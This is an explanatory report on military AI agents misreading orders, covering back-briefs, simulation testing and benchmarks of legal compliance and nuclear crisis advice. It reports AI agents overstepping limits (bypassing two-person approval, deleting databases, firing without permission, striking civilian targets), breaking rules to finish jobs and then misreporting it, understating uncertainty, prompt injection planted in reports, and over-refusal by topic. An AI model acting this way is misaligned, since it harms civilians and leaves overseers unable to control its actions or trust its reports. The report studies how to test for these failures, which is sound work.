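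*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) describes a similar failure in a test with a military setting, where four small language models directed a group of agents in response to ten mission commands. Some models sent several agents to the east gate and left other gates uncovered. The smallest model, Gemma-2B, succeeded every time, while a larger one, Qwen-2.5-7B, failed completely in three of the five mission types. Ten commands are too few to rank the models. All four are also far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the test shows only that the failure is possible.

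An agent can also drift from its goal over weeks. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 documented incidents by what went wrong between people and agents. In one, people persuaded an agent running a vending business to hold giveaways and cut prices to zero, and the business was broke within three weeks.

### Context from an earlier situation

On Monday the townspeople have left, and the commander allows drones to fly over the town. On Wednesday families start to return, but the permission is still in the agent's memory.

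Wang and colleagues recount how Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, used elevated access inherited from an engineer to bypass the rule that two people must approve such changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

An agent can also lose context that it still needs. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that a user's agent deleted items without her approval, although she had told it to wait. She attributed this to the agent summarising its own history to save space and leaving out her instruction.

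An autonomous agent could plausibly lose track of the limits in an order. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that details can disappear when a model compresses a long session, and that earlier models sometimes treated a mid-task correction as a new goal and forgot the original limits. The Astra model can keep searchable notes instead of compressing the session. With any model, it is safer to repeat the permanent limits whenever the order changes.

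Clearing the memory does not help when the old context comes from training. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, imagine a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Similarly, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that a system rewarded for following doctrine may do badly against an enemy who fights irregularly.

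### False information around a genuine order

One of the company's key tasks at the river was to keep enemy armour out of range of the crossing. Suppose the enemy sets up inflatable tanks five kilometres downstream. The order is genuine and the agent understands its purpose, but it mistakes the decoys for real tanks and concludes that the order requires it to send its drones downstream.

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how an enemy can change how an agent interprets an order without altering the order itself. In its invented scenario, eight drones are watching a contested river crossing when false sensor data suggest that a valuable target is nearby. Three of the drones accept the data with high confidence, although their operator has not endorsed that assessment.

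Inflatable tanks fool people as well, but language models have a further weakness. They receive both orders and reports as text, so a sentence planted in a report can work as an instruction. OpenAI tested its models against known attacks of this kind, hidden in search results and the output of other tools. GPT-5.1 scored 42% for resistance and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91%. Despite this large improvement, an enemy who can plant many sentences needs only one to work.

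### One order followed into its sub-goals

Davidovic names four features that make language-model agents attractive to armed forces. Initiative lets an agent send another sensor or change its method without consulting a person. Interpretation lets it combine messy information, such as a patrol's report of "a small convoy" and a drone video of four vehicles. Goal-directedness lets it break a goal into sub-goals and reorder them as things change. Memory lets it use past observations to make sense of new ones.

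The same features produce the errors described above. An agent with initiative can act in situations its orders don't cover, and one that interprets its orders can read them too literally or too freely, or be deceived. A goal-directed agent can pursue a number or a sub-goal instead of the aim, and one with memory can retain a permission after the reason for it has gone. Removing these features would leave engineers with something like the older software that could pursue only goals coded in advance.

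Davidovic's example of an order is "maintain air superiority over sector 7". Air superiority means enough control of the air for friendly forces to operate without serious interference from the enemy, which does not require an empty sky. Davidovic suggests that an agent might derive sub-goals for surveillance, threat identification and interceptor coordination, then reorder them when a new radar track appears. The readings in this table illustrate what could go right or wrong at each point.

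| What the agent works out | A reading the commander would accept | A possible misreading | Feature involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the order requires | Friendly aircraft can work in the sector | Every unknown aircraft must leave or be shot down | Interpretation |
| Surveillance | Watch the approaches the enemy is likely to use | Cover the largest possible area, with every radar switched on and easy for the enemy to locate | Goal-directedness |
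| Threat identification | Check a new track against today's flight plans | Label the track hostile because a similar one came before an attack last month | Memory |
| Interception | Move interceptors closer and ask before they fire | Send them across a border to meet the track sooner | Initiative |
| New priorities | Watch the new track and keep some cover elsewhere | Turn every sensor towards it | Goal-directedness |

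In Davidovic's example of threat identification, the agent's apparent misreading might turn out to be correct. The agent had marked an area as low-threat six hours earlier. It then recalls that a similar radar pattern once preceded an ambush, and raises its assessment. An officer who does not know what is in the agent's memory cannot easily tell whether it has spotted a real threat or made a mistake.

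A rule such as "ask before engaging" would help, but Davidovic points out that a language model applying the rule also interprets it. For instance, it would have to judge whether jamming the aircraft's radar counts as engaging.

### How often agents misread orders

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often agents misread orders. Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents, and in 261 of them an agent went beyond what its user understood to be the task. The agent was leading the work in 91 of those. The incidents come from public reports of harm, so they show the variety of failures but can't be used to estimate their frequency.

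Agents show signs of improvement. Mittal and colleagues found that the share of reported failures in which agents departed from instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% over 18 months. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a hard or impossible hacking task would attack something outside its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when run without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

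Progress is uneven, though, since GPT-5.6 was more prone to exceed its instructions than GPT-5.5. An armed force that adopts each new model within weeks of release can't assume that it will stay within its orders more reliably than the last one.

### How small errors add up

Even a low error rate matters in a long mission. Suppose that carrying out an order takes 20 steps, that each depends on the ones before, and that the agent reads each step correctly 98% of the time. The chance that it reads all of them correctly is

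0.98 × 0.98 × … (20 times) = 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, or 67%.

If an agent reads each step of an order correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 36% chance of reading all the steps of a 50-step order correctly. To have a 95% chance of reading all 20 steps of a shorter order correctly, it would need to read each one correctly about 99.7% of the time. The 98% is only an illustration, as no one has measured such a figure for military orders.

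The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. In practice, errors probably cluster. If the agent misreads the purpose at the start, many later steps will be wrong too, and Wang and colleagues note that an unnoticed error can carry over into later actions. Clustering changes how many missions are free of error. If each step still goes wrong 2% of the time but all the errors fall in the same missions, 98% of missions are free of error and the other 2% are wrong at every step. At the opposite extreme, if no mission contains more than one error, only 60% are free of error.

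The 67% chance of a fully correct mission also applies only if nobody corrects errors. If a check after each step caught and fixed half of them, the chance would rise to 82%. If it caught and fixed nine in ten, the chance would be 96%. The agent's own checks are least useful against the most serious error, misreading the goal, because the agent will compare its results with the wrong goal.

People may not catch the worst errors either. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures that users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

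### Human subordinates misread orders too

Holding agents to a standard that officers do not meet would be unfair. In Shattuck's experiment, company commanders missed their superiors' intent almost half the time. The Charge of the Light Brigade is probably the most famous of many worse cases in history.

On 25 October 1854, at Balaclava in the Crimea, the British commander Lord Raglan saw from high ground that Russian troops seemed about to remove some captured guns from a nearby ridge. He sent his cavalry commander, Lord Lucan, a written order to advance rapidly and "try to prevent the enemy carrying away the guns". Lucan was in the valley below and could not see those guns. He asked Captain Nolan, who had brought the order, which guns Raglan meant, and Nolan gestured vaguely. The Light Brigade then charged the guns Lucan could see, a Russian battery at the far end of the valley, with more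 Russian guns along both sides. About 110 of its roughly 670 men died.

Raglan's order didn't specify which guns he meant, because he assumed that Lucan could see what he saw. It did state a purpose, which was to stop the enemy from carrying away the guns. That might have saved the brigade, since nobody was carrying away the guns at the end of the valley. A better-written order would have helped Lucan, as it would help an agent, but the two cases differ in three ways.

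One difference is speed. Lucan and Lord Cardigan, who led the Light Brigade, had time to discuss the danger before the charge. They went ahead anyway, but Lucan held back his other brigade once he saw what was happening. By contrast, Wang and colleagues list a coding agent that deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds.

Many machines may also run copies of the same model. At Balaclava, French cavalry under a different commander attacked the guns on one side of the valley, which spared the survivors some of the fire on their way back. Copies of one model are less likely to act differently from one another. Suppose ten officers each have a 10% chance of misreading an order, independently of one another. The chance that all ten misread it is one in ten billion. If ten copies of a model each had the same 10% chance but always made the same mistake, the chance that all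 ten misread it would be 10%. Real copies vary somewhat because language models' outputs are partly random. But using different products may not remove the problem. When Qu and colleagues asked four agents to tidy a folder, three of them deleted the same passwords. However, a developer who finds a fault in shared software can correct every copy at once.

The last difference is that an agent may lack knowledge that people share. Lucan was wrong about which guns Raglan meant, but he knew what guns, cavalry and a captured position were, and Raglan could have prevented the mistake by naming the ridge. An agent may be missing something the commander would never think to explain. An officer who sends soldiers to clear a track doesn't warn them about minefield tape, and has no reason to suspect that the bulldozer needs the warning.

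## Testing whether an agent has understood

Before an agent sets off, a commander can look for gaps like the missing warning about minefield tape. The quickest check, a back-brief, takes a few minutes. The most thorough checks need a simulator and hundreds of runs, so somebody has to do them long before the operation.

### The back-brief

Armies already use back-briefs with people. *Backbriefs*, an appendix to a US Army guide, describes two uses. Straight after receiving an order, subordinates repeat what the commander wants them to do and why, including tasks that the order only implies. Later, when they have a plan, they explain how they will carry out the order. The Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose* adds that a back-brief lets the commander find discrepancies between the overall plan and a subordinate's.

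Asking an agent to explain its plan is probably more useful than asking it to repeat the order. A drone might be ordered to look at a ford and stay "well away" from people. It may simply return the same words when the commander asks it to repeat the order. If the commander asks for its plan instead, it may answer that it will keep 50 metres from anyone it sees, and the commander can change that to 200.

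*Backbriefs* warns that this check exposes fewer problems than a hands-on rehearsal, and that many units rely on it alone. Doing so is riskier with agents, because language models are very good at restating text.

### Why a correct paraphrase does not prove correct action

The best evidence comes from office work. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 openly available models on jobs that they could finish only by breaking a rule, such as making a payment that lacked a second signature. Nobody was available to grant permission, so the right response was to leave the job unfinished and report back. Agents broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it in the request, and in 32.2% when it appeared only in an internal document. Telling the agents to keep going until the job was done raised these rates to 8.5% and 43.6%.

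An AI judge read 98 violations of document rules and found that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. If a commander had asked for a back-brief at that moment, the agent could have given a correct one. When told to keep going, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%, so a back-brief is much better evidence from some models than from others.

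These results also suggest that a limit may bind the agent less in a document it has to look up than in the order itself. Standing instructions save effort, but repeating the most important limits in the order is safer.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested a simpler example in which a small model had to find its way through a grid of walls. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly answered a separate question about whether the way was blocked. Three cases are too few to show how common the problem is. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "knowing-doing gap" for the same pattern in other settings, such as models that predict an opponent's next move but fail to adapt to it.

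A back-brief can also go out of date. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, replaced agents' working history with a summary partway through a task. Agents took a forbidden action in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the limits on their actions, and in none when it included them. The researchers omitted the limits on purpose, so 87% is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. On a long mission, the commander should still ask for a new back-brief that includes the limits whenever the agent has summarized its history.

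### Questions about cases the order leaves out

In the story by Hepworth and colleagues, the casualty-transport robot's back-brief covered the mission, the route and the main constraints, but not what the robot would do if the radio failed. Asking about that might have revealed the rule that relaxed the robot's limits.

A commander can question an agent much as Shattuck questioned company commanders, by describing a change in the situation and asking what the agent would do next. The change might be that the depth gauge is gone, that the people at the ford may be soldiers, or that nobody answers the radio. Writing down the right answers first helps, because a fluent answer can seem right to someone who has not yet decided what the right one is.

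The commander can ask the agent separately which exceptions it may use, and when. In the sample that Lee and colleagues had judged, agents most often broke a rule by finding the normal route closed and then using an emergency option whose conditions were not met.

This check has two weaknesses. The agent's answers are still only words, and the commander can ask only about cases that come to mind.

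### Rehearsal in simulation

After the back-brief, army units may hold a rehearsal. The U.S. Army's *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose* describes rehearsals in which participants fight out the plan in real time. An agent can do the same in a simulator, where evaluators see what it does as well as what it says it will do.

The simulator has to make the forbidden action possible. Ying and colleagues saw no violations in runs where the software offered no way to commit one. If a simulated drone cannot enter the airspace over the town, the rehearsal gives no evidence that a real drone would stay out. Some runs should also make the aim impossible to achieve within the limits, as Lee and colleagues did, because an agent then has the most reason to break those limits.

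Evaluators should judge the result by the state of the simulated world, not by the agent's account of it. Lee and colleagues used code to check whether the agent had changed something it had to leave alone. They found that agents often did not disclose these violations in their final reports.

A simulator contains only what its builders put in. If they left out minefield tape, the bulldozer will pass.

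### Repeated runs

A language model can respond differently to the same order each time, so one successful rehearsal is weak evidence that it has understood. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) shows how much the outcome can vary. Drinkall ran 90 simulations, 30 with each of three models. Each simulation was a 14-turn air conflict between six fictional countries, all controlled by the same model. On each turn, a country chose up to three actions from 30 options, ranging from diplomacy to strikes on hospitals and refugee camps.

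| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |

All three models therefore broke the principle of distinction, the rule in the law of war against attacking civilian targets. Drinkall also estimated the civilian casualties from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target (one with both civilian and military uses, such as a power station). The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, an increase that a shorter test would not have shown.

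Gemini 2.5 struck a civilian target in 5 of its 30 runs. If its true rate is one in six, a tester who ran the simulation once would have an 83% chance of seeing no such strike, and one who ran it ten times would still have a 16% chance.

Rarer failures take many more runs to find. Suppose an agent completes *n* runs without a failure. A common way to find the highest failure rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result is to solve

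(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

After 30 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the agent's failure rate is about 9.5%, so the agent could still be failing almost one time in ten. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 runs without a failure. Both figures assume that the runs are independent and that the real mission resembles the test.

Drinkall's percentages should not be read as predictions. Half the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and there were no human players for comparison. A single run could include up to 252 actions, so even Llama 3.1's 3.47 strikes were a small share of its choices. All three models are now out of date, and none had been adapted for military use.

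### Changed wording and misleading context

To test whether an agent's response depends on incidental wording, testers change a detail that should make no difference, since repeating an identical order cannot show this. Drinkall set the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. The number of civilian strikes did not differ significantly between regions, but Gemini 2.5 struck dual-use targets 1.82 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea.

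Testers can also leave the order unchanged and degrade the information around it. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. It scores each model's plan from 0 to 1 on its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of its own troops. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with full information, 0.74 with 40% of the information removed, and 0.48 with 40% replaced by conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources.

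When reports conflicted, models tended to pick one and ignore the contradiction instead of becoming more cautious. A good agent would often ask a question in such a scenario, so a test should give credit for asking. An enemy may still use deceptions that the testers did not think of and so could not test.

### Legal limits that the order does not mention

Commanders do not restate the law of war in every order, so an agent has to recognise when it applies. WARBENCH mainly tests this. Li and colleagues wrote dilemmas into the scenarios, such as human shields and military targets beside protected buildings. Three military lawyers turned the legal principles into checklists, and three AI models judged each plan against them by majority vote. The compliance score measures how often the tested model's recommendation respected a legal limit when one applied.

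| Model | Compliance | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The last three are small models that can run on a laptop, and they sometimes recommended strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects hospitals. Li and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and the makers of Qwen have since released newer models.

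Small differences in the table mean little. The judges were three of the models tested: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. In a check on 27 scenarios, AI judges using the checklists agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time on average. Judging errors might explain the gap between 92.0% and 88.5%, but they are very unlikely to explain the gap between 92.0% and 31.0%.

Among comparable models, a buyer can infer little about compliance with the law from how often a model refuses military requests. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and complied slightly less. Li and colleagues conclude that refusals and compliance are unconnected, but their figures support only the narrower claim about comparable models, because the large commercial models both refused more and complied more than the small ones.

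The likely reason is that refusals depended on the topic. The three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet region, although the violence was similar. Such refusals may come from a filter for sensitive subjects, which does not improve the plans the model does produce.

Li and colleagues also found that models which recognised more of the legal limits complied more, and concluded that most violations came from failing to notice a limit. Lee and colleagues found the opposite in office work, where agents usually noticed the rule and broke it anyway. Both failures probably occur, and a back-brief helps mainly with failures to notice. When models in WARBENCH reasoned before answering, compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest telling a model to list three legal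 constraints before it recommends a plan, which is in effect a short back-brief on the law.

### Turning the results into a score

Sahoo proposes a single number for how well an agent reads orders, the interpretive alignment score. A panel of military operators writes test orders and records exactly what each one means. The agent receives each order, both in normal conditions and with misleading information around it. Evaluators then work out from its actions, and from its reasoning if they can see it, what it took the order to mean. For each order they set a distance *d* between the intended and the actual meaning, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. With *N* orders, the score is 1 minus the average distance:

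score = 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *N*.

Here is an invented test with five orders.

| Order | What the agent did | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph the ford | Photographed it | 0 |
| Report vehicles near the crossing | Reported them, and a parked tractor too | 0.05 |
| Keep clear of the town | Kept further away than it needed to | 0.05 |
| Be back by 0300 | Came back at 0306 | 0.10 |
| Do not fire until I confirm | Fired after a minute without an answer | 0.80 |

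The distances add up to 1.00, so the average is 0.20 and the score is 0.80. Sahoo's alert level is 0.7, so this score would not trigger an alert even though the agent had fired without permission.

An average is a poor pass mark because good results on easy orders can outweigh a disastrous mistake on a hard one. A supplier could raise the score from 0.80 to 0.98 by adding 45 simple orders that the agent reads perfectly, but the agent would still fire without permission.

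The distances are also open to dispute. Sahoo acknowledges that nobody has yet designed the function that would produce them, so in practice they depend on the evaluators' judgment. Distance in meaning also does not measure harm. "Abort" and "suspend" are close in meaning, but a drone that confuses them may hover when it should have left, and be shot down.

Sahoo proposes that the agency buying the system should design the test and set the pass mark, which is better than leaving either to the supplier. The agency could then require the system to pass separately on every order that involves force, civilians or stopping, and use the average score only to compare versions of the same system.

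### From a benchmark to a fielded system

A published benchmark score applies to a particular model in a particular set-up, and a fielded system may differ in important ways. Drones and vehicles may have to run small, compressed models. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B to about a quarter of its normal size, its legal compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. A supplier who quotes results for the full-size model may therefore make the product seem much safer than it is. The surrounding software also affects how a model behaves, as the civilian coding agents showed, and so does an instruction to be persistent.

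WARBENCH and Drinkall's simulations used written descriptions, while a fielded agent may work from camera images, radar and broken radio messages. Neither benchmark had a commander give the model an order and then check whether it had understood. Neither tested a system that a military had adapted for its own use, which could do better or worse. The benchmarks are most useful for ruling out weak models and showing what to test in the real product.

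Before accepting an agent, a buyer should ask for:

- results for the exact version on offer, with the same compression, instructions and tools;
- the test orders with their intended meanings, which officers independent of the supplier wrote down before the runs;
- the number of runs for each order and a description of every serious failure;
- results from runs in which the agent could break a limit and could not succeed without doing so;
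- logs that show what the agent did beside what it reported;
- a promise to repeat the tests after any change to the model.

The last item could be hard to enforce in the US military, given its aim of fielding new models within 30 days of release.

A commander in the field cannot run 299 simulations, and needs a short record of what kinds of orders this version of the agent has carried out, how often, and how it failed. Otherwise the commander has little evidence beyond the agent's own description of what it will do. The record also lets the commander focus the back-brief and a few questions on what is new about the mission. In the story by Hepworth and colleagues, the army had trained, evaluated and certified the vehicle for casualty evacuation months before the operation.

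## How AI advice changes the options a commander sees

Back-briefs and simulations show how an agent interprets an order, but not whether it was the right order to give. AI may have helped to shape the order before either takes place. A commander who uses a decision-support system still chooses, but only among the options that reached the briefing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

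### From 400 reports to three options

In the earlier invented example of a river crossing, the enemy has blown up the bridge, and at 0100 the brigade commander has half an hour to decide where to cross. An AI system turns the roughly 400 reports received since dusk into a briefing with three options, and nothing malfunctions.

| Step | What the software does | What the commander doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
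| Selecting reports | Keeps 40 that mention vehicles, guns or the river | A call from the mayor: families are sheltering in the mill beside the ford |
| Ranking threats | Lists tanks to the north first, because they have the most firepower | An enemy drone team near the ford, in fifth place on a screen that shows three |
| Summarising | Writes "six tanks north of the town" | The patrol's own words, three hours old: "possibly six, through trees" |
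| Generating options | Drafts 12 plans that all cross before first light, as the planning guidance requires | A plan to cross a day later, if the garrison can hold |
| Cutting them down | Scores the 12 on time and expected vehicle losses, and keeps the top three | A slower crossing upstream that would keep the fighting away from the town |
| Presenting them | Puts the ford first, with an "85% chance of success", and a pontoon bridge last, with a "20% risk of failure" | That the two plans differ by only five percentage points |

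The commander picks the ford, which satisfies any rule that a human must decide. If the mayor's call had reached the briefing, the same commander might have picked the pontoon bridge. The wording in the last row also matters because it puts a success rate beside a failure rate, a standard example of framing. *Stop Saying "AI"* warns that framing effects in decision-support systems can undermine the careful weighing of variables.

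Human staffs also do all six of these things, and a tired captain may leave out the mayor's call as easily as the software does. But the commander can ask the captain what else came in that night. The commander can learn what the software left out only if the system keeps the rejected reports and plans where somebody can find them.

Options can also change while the team is working on them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a targeting team that asks an AI system for ways to strike a target. The system looks for options that minimise the risk to civilians and friendly forces. When the target prepares to move, the team asks for options that use only forces already in position. The new plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius. In their scenario, the system flags this and updates its estimate of civilian harm. If it had shown only that the new plan was quicker, the team might have approved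 a strike they would otherwise have refused.

### What a briefing leaves out

Mission analysis is the planning stage in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 language models do it. For each of ten invented crises, the models read ten to twelve documents and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another AI model marked the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail items written by planning experts. The best model passed 62% of the items.

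About 60% of the missed requirements were plain omissions. Fewer than 2% involved wrong or unsupported statements, although 28% fitted no category. Models included 58% of the points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that required several facts, and 33% of those that a planner would have to infer. One brief by Claude Opus 5 referred to "willing regional partners" instead of naming the seven governments listed in a table in the documents, an omission that an officer would not find by checking the phrase for errors.

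The models did worst, at 31%, on what the commander still needed to find out before deciding. They also expressed less doubt than the documents did. Where the experts had identified a possible mistake about the known facts, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, models made it 44% of the time. The 44% figure is less certain than the one for omissions, because human planners and the AI marker agreed less often about these mistakes.

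Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks the loss of doubt is partly deliberate. She argues in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* that developers design many AI agents to inspire confidence, so the agents understate their uncertainty and hide it from users.

Scores on MA-Bench rose when the researchers removed the word limit, so the limit caused some of the omissions. A commander who demands one page instead of ten will probably get a brief that leaves out more. The benchmark contains no briefs written by people, because writing one takes a planning team a week or more. It therefore can't show whether a human staff would have left out less.

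### How fast and how good AI-generated plans are

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies build AI tools in about two weeks, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, use them in simulated combat. A larger version in May 2026, called MASH, linked three tools in a chain.

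| Trial | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for people | Errors about as common as people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft a course of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's options viable, against 48% of people's |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify objects, match weapons and draft courses of action | Five or six tasks in the time one used to take | Analysis still under way when officials described the trial |

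The gain in speed is large, but the evidence doesn't support a precise figure. The times for DASH 2, which Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, imply that the software was 120 times faster. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the trials, said it was sixteen times faster. The two figures may cover different parts of the task. The figure for MASH is one captain's estimate, reported in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

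AI can produce options faster than an officer can read them. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the solutions to one problem. In practice, the software has to rank the list, and the officer sees the top of it.

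Evidence on quality is more mixed. In DASH 2, about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said a single fix would have raised this above 90%. As an example of what went wrong, General Claude said a tool could choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking cloud into account.

The 97% in DASH 3 looks much better. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports it without explaining how evaluators decided which options were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds several cautions from Ohlund. The organisers deliberately made the problems unfamiliar and put the participants under stress. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems included a strange electromagnetic signal and a drifting Navy ship. Everyone had about 20 pages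 to read beforehand, and people forgot details under pressure. The company with the best tool had reworked all the spreadsheets and text so that its software could use them.

The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical human performance. DASH 3 is good evidence that software can beat hurried people at an unfamiliar problem with well-prepared data, but weak evidence about how it compares with an experienced staff working on familiar problems. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

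An expert can mark the answers to all these tasks as workable or not. Many command decisions can't be marked this way, and the trials have only begun to address them. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speed or quality figures for a later DASH trial, but in it Ohlund says the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

### The pull of the first answer

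A plan that arrives first can influence people even if it is bad. On 18 July 2025 a team in a wargame at the US Army War College asked Donovan, a Scale AI system running the model GPT-4o, for a plan as soon as the organisers allowed it. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on the team's resources. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that the players took 30 minutes to realise this. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

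Psychologists call this anchoring, which means adjusting too little from the first answer one sees. Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal. It shows that military planners can anchor on an AI plan, but not how often they do.

A team that anchors on the first answer also depends on luck, because a language model may answer the same question differently next time.

### What eight models recommend in a nuclear crisis

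Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but AI may still shape the advice those people receive. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examines what that advice might be. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios: 76 on escalation, and 25 each on arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and deciding whether to start one. The researchers varied the country making the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure, producing 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving 380,560 responses.

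In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The models chose a nuclear option in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers. Almost all of these choices were threats. Nuclear use made up under 2% of each model's answers, and Claude never chose it.

A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asks only once, or a tester who runs only one simulation, may therefore miss a recommendation that the model would make on another run. Consistent answers do not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

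The nuclear share depended heavily on which country the model was advising. Averaged over all the models, it was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States, which had the lowest rate. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear policies. Some of the models' reasoning about China, for example, cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. But a staff that asked one of these models to play North Korea in a wargame would see many nuclear threats, and could not tell from the benchmark whether the real North Korea would make so many.

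Some prompts also described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This added wording had a smaller effect. It increased the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, and made no significant difference for the other five models.

The list of options also affected the models' answers. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. The original options were only to cooperate or refuse, and in all 14 answers the models proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A commander whose briefing lists two options may not learn that the software would have recommended a third.

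The scenarios have no correct answers, so 23% is not an error rate. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison, and each prompt is a single multiple-choice question, unlike crisis games in which models play states over many turns. The benchmark doesn't measure how much the recommendations influence people. Measuring that requires experiments with people, such as the comparison of West Point cadets and the general public in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026).

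### The same question in Japanese

Even the language of a question can change the advice an AI gives. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise Alpha, one of two fictional nations competing for a resource in a board game. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins the game at once with no risk of retaliation. The prompt describes nine rounds of rising tension and asks for a move in the tenth and last. It doesn't mention civilians or ethics.

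Touchent gave each model the same prompt in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, 30 times per language, in three situations. Alpha was losing, level with its opponent, or so far ahead that it would win anyway. The table shows how often five of the models recommended a launch in English and in Japanese.

| Model | Alpha losing | Level | Alpha far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
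| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% → 0% | 33% → 0% | 7% → 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |

Like GPT-5.2, the other four models launched in most runs, whatever the language. Switching away from English did not always make launches less frequent. When Alpha was far ahead, Gemini Pro launched in every French and Portuguese run, compared with about half of the English ones.

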